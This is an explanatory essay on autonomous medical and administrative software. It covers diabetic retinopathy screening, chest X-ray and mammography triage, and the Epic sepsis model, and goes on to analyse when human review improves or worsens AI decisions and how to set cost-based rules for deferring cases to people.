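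Most of the people the software missed had less dangerous disease. According to the photographs, 38 people had disease that threatened their sight, and the software detected 37 of them. Abràmoff and his co-authors also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected between 33% and 73% of cases by examining eyes directly, although those studies involved other patients.

The system's true sensitivity could be somewhat below the 85% target, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test required only good evidence that sensitivity was above 75%. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff worked with the company. To limit bias, a contractor locked the software and kept IDx away from the results until the data were final.

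#### Evidence since the trial

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a later test in which EyeArt, a competitor to IDx-DR, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral across 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme. This does not show that EyeArt is better than IDx-DR, because the two studies used different patients and definitions of disease. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a third system, AEYE-DS, in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients.

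Screening in a doctor's office is meant to reach people who would otherwise miss it, so a clinic needs to know whether patients complete screening and follow-up as well as whether the system is accurate. In ACCESS, a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered the autonomous system completed screening, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The system removed the need for a separate screening appointment, but patients with an abnormal result still had to see a specialist, and only 16 of the 25 did.

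A change of camera can also require new evidence. The maker of IDx-DR later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. The pictures have less contrast and cover less of the retina, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The original trial had tested the software with a different camera, so the company ran another study at eight primary care sites.

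### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, autonomous software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, checks whether an adult's chest X-ray is normal rather than whether it shows one particular disease. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist reading them and sends all others to a radiologist. It therefore never decides that a patient is ill. In 2022, ChestLink became the first product of its kind to receive European certification for autonomous use, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Oxipit's *Embracing AI for Efficient Chest X-ray Reporting and Quality Assurance* describes a clinic that uses it routinely.

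Developers of software that reports X-rays without a radiologist set a strict threshold for calling an X-ray normal, to avoid missing disease. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists determined which X-rays were abnormal. The tool detected 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) but identified only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It could therefore have reduced the number of X-rays the radiologists had to read by only about 8%.

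Ten of the 130 X-rays that the tool classified as normal were abnormal, or one in 13. That is much worse than a sensitivity of 99.1% might suggest, because nearly three quarters of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. Only one of the ten was critical. The hospitals' reports had mentioned an abnormality in just 72% of the abnormal X-rays, but some of the omissions were probably not errors, because radiologists may deliberately leave out a minor or long-known finding.

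Larger British studies found few serious misses. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different product at five hospital sites for a year without letting it affect care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays, but radiologists would still have read the other 50,661. Among the X-rays that nobody would have read, the rate was about 0.25%, or one in 400. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that ChestLink had 15 clinically significant disagreements with clinicians among the 9,821 X-rays it called normal, or about one in 650.

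These British figures depend on the original reports, so if the software and the clinician both missed a tumour, the researchers had no disagreement to investigate. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes a trial of software that moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis if the software and the radiologist had both flagged the X-ray, and 177 days if both had judged it normal. Even a correct report of a normal X-ray can be falsely reassuring, because X-rays miss about one lung cancer in five.

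British hospitals cannot yet let software report X-rays on its own. The rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They support changing the rules if the evidence and safeguards are good enough. They cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

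### Mammograms with two readers, one or none

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas.

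The software decided how many radiologists read a mammogram, and radiologists decided whether a woman needed more tests. As with the flag on a disability claim, the same output decided how staff time was used but only advised on the result that mattered most to the person. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

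The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than usual. It passed narrowly, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher. But the confidence interval also includes a ratio of 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The difference between 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other could be due to chance.

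Sensitivity improved from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the improvement came from finding 29% more cancers at screening. Earlier detection can save lives, but some of the additional tumours might never have caused harm, and the trial cannot show which ones.

A Spanish trial, AITIC, tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms. According to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), the strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and increased cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also increased recalls for further tests by 14.8%, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. The extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, because leaving mammograms unread cannot add recalls. According to *New research examines autonomous AI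 reading of mammograms*, published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, every mammogram also had the standard double reading, so no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

Morgan Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received certification in September for autonomous reports on normal breast screenings in 32 European countries. The MASAI trial is weak evidence for this use because a radiologist read every mammogram. How much work the software removes depends on the threshold its makers or users set for clearing a mammogram. In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews, software automatically cleared between 20% and 70% of mammograms.

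### The Epic sepsis model

Meanwhile, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted an advisory tool with much weaker public evidence. The tool was a model from Epic, a company whose software stores many American hospitals' patient records. It used those records to warn staff when a patient might have sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. A clinician still decided whether to examine or treat the patient.

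In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in JAMA Internal Medicine, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported to hospitals. At a threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts were most useful for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, but the model flagged only 183 of these patients.

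Part of the problem was that the developers had defined the onset of sepsis partly by when clinicians began treatment. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating that suspicion. Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested this in *NEJM AI* in 2024 by counting only predictions made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. On those predictions, the model did little better than chance.

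Epic released a revised version in 2022 that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. The FDA's current guidance treats software that generates an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because the decision is urgent. In 2024 the agency authorised a different product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines patient records with laboratory results to estimate the risk of sepsis.

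Having a clinician involved gave hospitals a reason to trust the original model, but the clinician had no warning to review when the model failed to give one. The FDA calls this kind of automation error, in which someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them, an error of omission. A hospital's staff can make every decision themselves and still look less carefully at patients who have no alert.

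### What made narrow autonomy acceptable

Five features support letting IDx-DR act alone. The software answers a narrow question, experts can check its answer, and it abstains when the photographs are poor. A positive result leads to a specialist instead of directly to treatment, and the maker accepts responsibility for errors. Each feature helps, but the other systems show that each can fail or not be required.

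Software that answers a narrow question is easier to test, but patients may think its answer covers more than it does. In the pivotal trial, six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, tested negative for diabetic retinopathy. The software was not looking for glaucoma, so these results were not errors. But a patient told that her eye test was negative may reasonably think that her eyes are healthy and skip a full examination. Software can also be inaccurate on a narrow question, as the Epic model was.

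An expert's answer can serve as a check only if experts agree on what the software should find. Retinopathy has an established grading scale, but Nash and colleagues note that radiologists have no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. Signs of age that are unremarkable in an 80-year-old might need investigation in a 30-year-old. A study that counts such changes as normal will report fewer errors than one that does not, and its software will seem to save more work. European rules did not require radiologists to agree on a definition before ChestLink was certified.

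A high share of correct negative results can also reflect how rare a disease is. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 346 chest X-rays in which four patients had a collapsed lung. The software detected three, and 99.7% of its negative results were correct. Software that gave everyone a negative result would have been right for 342 of the 346, or 98.8%, without detecting a single collapsed lung.

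Abstention protects patients only from problems the software can detect. All 25 people with retinopathy whom IDx-DR missed had photographs that passed its quality check. Abstention also affects some groups more than others, since people with cataracts needed more attempts at a photograph and more often needed eye drops. A clinic that sent home everyone without a usable photograph would leave out many older patients, who are more likely to have cataracts. When the software gives no result, the patient is safe only if the clinic arranges another examination.

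The same is true of a referral. In ACCESS, nine of the 25 young people with abnormal results did not complete the next step, so the diagnosis did them little immediate good. After a negative result, the next step is to wait. Someone with early retinopathy can usually wait a year, but a patient with sepsis may have only hours. The long delays in diagnosing lung cancer show that reading an X-ray as normal can be dangerous even though it leads to no treatment.

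Practice varies most on who is responsible for errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR assumes liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use it, and calls this exceptional. The reasoning is that a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph cannot catch the software's mistakes. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it. However, a contract between a company and a clinic does not necessarily determine whom an injured patient can sue, and it would not cover a clinic that ignored a referral.

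Nash and colleagues say that the instructions for radiology software typically hold the professional responsible for every resulting decision, which makes little sense when no professional sees the X-ray. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital that chose the software, and British law has not settled the question.

Liability also depends on someone discovering the error, so the maker's promise to pay is of limited use to patients whose missed tumours nobody traces back to the X-ray. Radiologists who no longer read the X-rays that the software clears as normal won't notice when it is wrong. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists check a random sample. If one cleared X-ray in 400 has a serious finding that the software missed, a hospital that checks 100 a month will find one about every four months, and will need far longer to notice that the error rate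 has doubled.

### Software that writes the diagnosis

Language models can answer almost any medical question fluently, so defining what they have to get right is much harder. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to First Read, software that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives the maker, Aidoc, closer contact with the agency and priority review, but not permission to sell the product. Under FDA guidance, software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary can avoid the usual requirements, but First Read doesn't qualify because it analyses the X-ray itself.

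First Read drafts a report and leaves the final version to a radiologist, so it would be advisory if radiologists really checked its drafts. Checking a draft may be harder than checking a yes-or-no result, because a draft can describe the lungs correctly but leave out a broken rib. The radiologist will find the omission only by examining the image as carefully as if there were no draft.

Some AI already does more than draft; in Utah, for example, pilot programs let it renew or issue certain prescriptions. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients does not qualify for the FDA's exemption for professional tools, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. Covington notes that the new guidance still covers only software for professionals. If a man with chest pain asks a chatbot for help, reads that he probably has indigestion and stays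 home, no clinician sees him. The chatbot's answer has decided the case, even if the company calls its product a source of general information.

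## When human review improves a decision and when it worsens it

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a clinician reviews a chatbot's advice to a man with chest pain. If the chatbot blames indigestion, the clinician might notice that this does not explain his symptoms. But if the chatbot correctly tells him to call an ambulance, the clinician might talk him out of it.

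### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a program recommends approving or refusing each of 2,000 benefit claims, and a caseworker checks every recommendation. The caseworker corrects 40% of the program's errors and overturns 3% of its correct recommendations. The table compares the results for a program that errs in 5% of claims and one that errs in 20%.

| | Program errs in 5% of claims | Program errs in 20% of claims |
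|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 400 |
| Errors the caseworker corrects | 40 | 160 |
| Correct recommendations the caseworker overturns | 57 | 48 |
| Errors after review | 117 | 288 |
| Error rate after review | 5.85% | 14.4% |

Review by the same caseworker improves the less accurate program's results but worsens the more accurate program's. The more accurate program makes only 100 wrong recommendations that the caseworker could correct, and 1,900 right ones that the caseworker could mistakenly overrule.

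Let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. (In the earlier threshold formula, *w* stood for the harm from a wrongful payment.) Then:

final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Without review the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. This caseworker's review leaves the error rate unchanged when *e* equals *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 7%. The condition gets harder to meet as programs become more accurate. If a program errs in 5% of cases, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If it errs in 1%, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

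For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of the overrides must be right. An auditor can therefore check whether review helps by investigating a sample of overrides. With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so *c* should count only the errors the reviewer corrects.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 40 errors the caseworker corrected were wrongful refusals, the 57 she introduced were wrongful payments, and a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The review then prevented 160 units of harm and caused 57, so it was worth having even though the number of errors rose.

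### People against formulas

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas long before machine learning. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

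In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical predictions with experts' predictions, and found that the statistical method did at least as well in all of them. Grove and Meehl summarise a later meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly better in eight. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

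The experts usually had all the information the formula used, and more. In a 1943 study, college counsellors interviewed each new student and read test scores and an eight-page form before predicting the student's grades. An equation that used only a test score and high school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. The counsellors' extra information did not make up for how they combined it.

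These studies compared people's predictions with a formula's, so they do not directly test what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and may change it. Practitioners often say they use both a formula and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl regard this as an evasion, because anyone making a prediction about a particular person must still combine the facts by one method or the other. If the formula's result supports parole and the psychiatrist opposes it, the decision can follow only one of them.

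Meehl accepted overriding a formula only when there was clear evidence against its prediction. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema, but a psychologist who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely disregard the prediction. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely had such clear evidence.

It can work well for a reviewer to override only in "broken leg" cases, where the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the program lacked. Suppose the caseworker whose program has a 5% error rate follows this rule. The caseworker corrects only 10 of the program's 100 errors but reverses only two correct recommendations, so the error rate falls to 4.6%. The more active caseworker raised it to 5.85%.

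### People who see the AI's answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments tested something close to human review.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An office that relies on caseworkers might therefore make fewer errors after giving them a program, and fewer still if it let the program decide by itself.

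The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

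| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% correct | 81% correct |
| AI alone | 73% correct | 73% correct |
| People who saw the AI's answer | 69% correct | 90% correct |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so *c* and *w* must account for the difference. With birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. With hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, but they did not test the idea.

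The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the averages are weak evidence of how accurate today's models are. The finding still matters as AI improves, because more tasks will fall into the group where people made the results worse. A more serious limitation is that many participants were students or online workers, who may review less well than trained staff with a full file. The results also varied widely, so the average can't reliably predict what will happen in a particular office.

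### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories that guide follow-up. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

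The first two columns of figures show how often radiologists chose the correct category. The last two come from putting those results into the review formula, with *e* at 30%.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong | Overall error rate | AI error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% | 43% |
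| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% | 28% |

Accepting every suggestion would have produced an error rate of 30%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. All three groups missed most of the wrong suggestions, as automation bias would predict, but they also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Telling them to trust the AI less might therefore have raised *w* along with *c*.

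These percentages should not be applied to a real clinic because, as the review article *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated. Radiologists can also disagree about the exact category without AI, so some rejected suggestions may reflect ordinary differences of opinion. But the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so a better model does not make the experiment outdated.

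A smaller study from July 2026 used a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted the same mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. Seeing the AI's output apparently made them much worse at catching the cancers it missed, as their median sensitivity on those cases fell from 71% to 39%. Where the AI raised a false alarm, they did somewhat better than before, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. The researchers selected the 60 cases, 28 of which the AI got wrong, so the study shows how people react to errors but not how often errors occur.

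Experience may protect reviewers from AI errors more on some tasks than on others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%, but each group's figure comes from only 30 readings.

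### Doctors and language models

Language models make review harder to study because a reviewer can question the model, and either may change their answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 American doctors in December 2024 and January 2025. The doctors worked through up to six written cases, giving possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. They used a customized GPT-4 that was instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and point out disagreements.

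One group of doctors saw GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other group first answered without AI, using ordinary resources such as Google, and then consulted GPT-4. Their initial answers scored 75% on average, and their final answers scored 82%. The doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85%, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

So GPT-4 helped the doctors, but the trial doesn't show that the doctors made GPT-4's answers better or worse. The difference between 85% and 87% was not statistically significant, and the score for GPT-4 alone came from only 30 responses. For the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting GPT-4 after answering on their own improved the doctors' answers in 52 cases and worsened them in 12.

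In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who used standard GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those without it, although GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit their custom instructions for the improvement. That may be right, but a larger share of doctors in the earlier trial had also never used generative AI (32%, compared with 8% in the later one).

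A larger study from China found a wider gap between the AI and the doctors it assisted. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 doctors to write treatment plans for difficult cases. Some plans were written with help from MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a system built on a medical language model. A panel of senior doctors had listed what a good plan for each case should cover. The doctors' plans scored 53 out of 100 without the system and 66 with it, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than the assisted doctors' plans.

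The doctors seem to have left out a lot of useful material the system gave them. But the score measured what the plans covered, not what happened to patients, and a doctor may omit a precaution that any colleague would take for granted. Several of the researchers work for the system's developer.

Trials with real patients are rarer. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes one in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

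GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the Everett trial cannot show how much doctors would add to current models. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists later systems, including OpenAI's o3 and the medical system AMIE, that outperformed doctors in comparative studies. If models keep improving and reviewers do not, more reviews will fail the test in the formula. The model also has an advantage on written cases because someone has already gathered and recorded the facts. A doctor in the room may notice that a patient is confused or in more pain than the notes suggest.

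### Rules that assume people can catch errors

Many governments require human oversight without evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most research suggests they cannot do.

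London police officers checking facial recognition matches believed the system was right three times as often as it was. Judges' overrides of risk scores have often made decisions worse. Green also cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more, even when it was wrong. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average.

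Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes a bad tool look safe and shifts blame to the person using it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

With an error rate that high, almost any review passes the formula's test. Suppose a detective rejected 80% of the false matches and kept every correct one. Out of 100 matches, about 23 would remain, and 19 of those would point to innocent people. Review would have helped a great deal, but the tool would still be unfit for making arrests. Green wants agencies to improve or abandon such a tool, and to prove that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

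The evidence is mixed. Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Colorado's new act also sets out four conditions for meaningful oversight, which none of the seven policies defined precisely. But a reviewer who satisfies all four could still overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones.

### Why good tools get careless reviewers

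People tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Researchers call this the *control problem*, and it affects experts as well as beginners. In the review formula, *c* may therefore fall as *e* falls. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in 1983, which Green applies to algorithms: an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes.

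One response is to keep a tool out of high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human expert, which protects the people affected when review fails. Suppose caseworkers working alone err in 4% of claims, and their office introduces a program that errs in 5%, expecting the caseworkers to catch its mistakes. If they gradually stop checking, the error rate rises to 5%. A program that errs in 2% would halve the office's errors even if caseworkers approved every decision without reading it.

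The control problem does not by itself justify choosing a worse tool. In the first table, alert reviewers using the 20% program still made errors in 14.4% of claims, far more than the 5% program would make without review. Comparing a tool with a human expert can also set too high a standard. For people with diabetes who miss their eye examinations, the alternative to screening software may be no examination.

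A large office can also divide the work. Software that is clearly better than people at one part of a decision, such as checking dates, can do that part alone, while staff handle the parts they do better. Staff then have work besides watching for rare mistakes.

### Designs that change the result

An office can raise *c* or lower *w* by changing how people review. One common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output. Green calls this promising. The 2026 mammography study suggests why, since readers caught far more of the cancers the AI missed when they had not seen its suggestions.

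In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's output did no better overall than those who saw it first. They scored about nine percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 was usually better than the doctors at these cases, so its influence may have helped those who saw its output first. An independent first judgement is most valuable where reviewers are good at the task and their errors differ from the AI's.

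The AI's judgement has to be independent too. GPT-4 had instructions to ignore the doctors' answers, but those answers seem to have influenced it. GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, and in 3% of cases where GPT-4 did. A doctor who took the agreement as confirmation could have been seeing their own diagnoses repeated. A hospital could avoid this by getting the model's answer before showing it the doctor's.

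A person and an AI can also judge a case independently and have their judgements combined, so that neither reviews the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. The best results came from combining several people with several models, which few clinics could do for every patient.

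Because reviewers do best when they have information the model lacks, an office could require caseworkers to write down which fact was missing or wrong in the model's assessment before they override it. This should prevent many overrides based on a vague impression. But if every override also needs a supervisor's approval and agreeing takes one click, busy staff will learn to agree. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of agreements would make it less attractive to agree without checking.

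Workload limits what human review can achieve. At ten minutes a claim, reviewing 2,000 claims takes 333 hours. With the 5% program, the caseworker spends more than eight hours for each error corrected, and a manager will be tempted to cut the time per claim. Reviewers who have only one minute per claim may not open the documents that would reveal an error. They might do more good by spending the same total time on 200 claims, at ten minutes each.

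Green notes that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests making people feel accountable for their own decisions. That requires telling them whether their decisions were right. An office could mix cases with known answers into the ordinary workload, some with correct outputs and some with deliberate errors, and count how many of each the reviewers overturn. It could use these counts to estimate both *c* and *w*, but someone would have to remove the test cases before they affected a real claimant.

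## Choosing which cases a system may settle

An office that cannot review every claim carefully can let software settle some and give its staff more time for the others. This is called *selective automation*. *Deferral* means sending a case to a person because the system should not settle it. The office can work out which claims to defer by weighing the harm from possible errors against the staff time a review would take.

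### A rule based on costs

Suppose a program estimates that a claimant is ineligible with probability *p*. Let *G* be the cost of a wrongful grant, *D* the cost of a wrongful denial and *r* the cost of a review. (In the earlier threshold formula, *p* was the probability that a claimant qualifies and *r* the harm from a wrongful refusal.) Assume for now that the program is well calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes. The office then has three options:

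- Approving the claim has an expected cost of *pG*.
- Denying it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*.
- Reviewing it costs *r*.

The software should settle a claim only if approving or denying it would cost no more than reviewing it. It therefore approves when *p* is at most *r*/*G*, denies when *p* is at least 1 − *r*/*D*, and sends the claims in between to review.

Suppose a wrongful denial is 19 times as bad as a wrongful grant, and five reviews are together as bad as one wrongful grant, so *G* = 1, *D* = 19 and *r* = 0.2. If *p* is the probability that a claim should be denied, the software approves claims with *p* at most 0.20, denies those with *p* at least about 0.99, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Without reviewers, the best policy would be to approve claims with *p* below 0.95 and deny those above it.

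The table applies these costs to the thousand claims from the earlier example.

| Probability of being ineligible | Claims | Cheapest option | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | Approve | 50 |
| 40% | 200 | Defer | 40 |
| 70% | 100 | Defer | 20 |
| 95% | 200 | Defer | 40 |
| All claims | 1,000 | | 150 |

Reviewing every claim would cost 200, and the best policy without reviewers would cost 390. The software denies no claims, because even in the 95% row one claimant in 20 qualifies.

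Staff may not have time to review all 500 deferred claims. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a limit on the share of cases that people can review. If this office can review only 300 claims, it should choose those where review saves the most. A review saves 0.75 on a claim in the 95% row, 0.50 in the 70% row and 0.20 in the 40% row. So the office should approve the 200 claims in the 40% row without review, which raises the total cost from 150 to 190.

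### Reviewer error, delay and lasting harm

The cost of deferring a claim includes the mistakes reviewers make. Suppose reviewers wrongly deny 2% of eligible claimants and wrongly approve 10% of ineligible ones. A review then has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.1*p* + 0.38(1 − *p*). The highest *p* at which the software should approve a claim rises from 0.20 to 0.45, while the lowest *p* at which it should deny one falls only slightly, from 0.989 to 0.984. Even a 2% rate of wrongful denial matters because each wrongful denial costs 19. The software should now approve a claim that has a 40% chance of being ineligible rather than send it to a reviewer.

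*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated this problem in an environmental case study. Without review, the system was right in 92.7% of cases. When the deferral rule ignored reviewers' mistakes, accuracy rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, a rule that accounted for their mistakes deferred 36.8% of cases instead of 44.0% and cut costs by about a fifth, but accuracy was still only 84.2%, lower than with no review. An office therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy before it can set its bounds, and it should do so on the kind of claims it defers, since claims that are hard for the program may also be hard for people.

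Delay also makes deferral more harmful, mainly for people who are eligible, so urgency is a good reason to automate more approvals but almost no reason to automate more denials. If we again assume that reviewers make no mistakes, and waiting for a review does 0.5 units of harm to each eligible claimant, the bound for approval rises from 0.20 to 0.47. If someone needs medicine urgently and waiting does 3 units of harm, it rises to 0.80. Even then, the bound for denial falls only from 0.989 to about 0.988.

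If a wrongful denial does permanent harm, *D* is higher and the software needs to be more certain before it denies a claim. With *D* at 190, *p* would have to be at least 0.999. Similarly, if the office can never recover money it pays by mistake, and *G* is therefore 4, the software should approve a claim only when *p* is at most 0.05.

Whether an error is reversible depends on what people do as well as what the law allows. Suppose the loss from a wrongful denial is 4 if an appeal corrects it and 19 if nothing does. If 80% of wrongly denied claimants appeal and win, the average loss is 7, and the software may deny when *p* is at least 0.971. If only 10% do, the average loss is 17.5 and the threshold rises to 0.989. An office that counted every denial as reversible because claimants have a right to appeal would set *D* at 4 and deny too many people.

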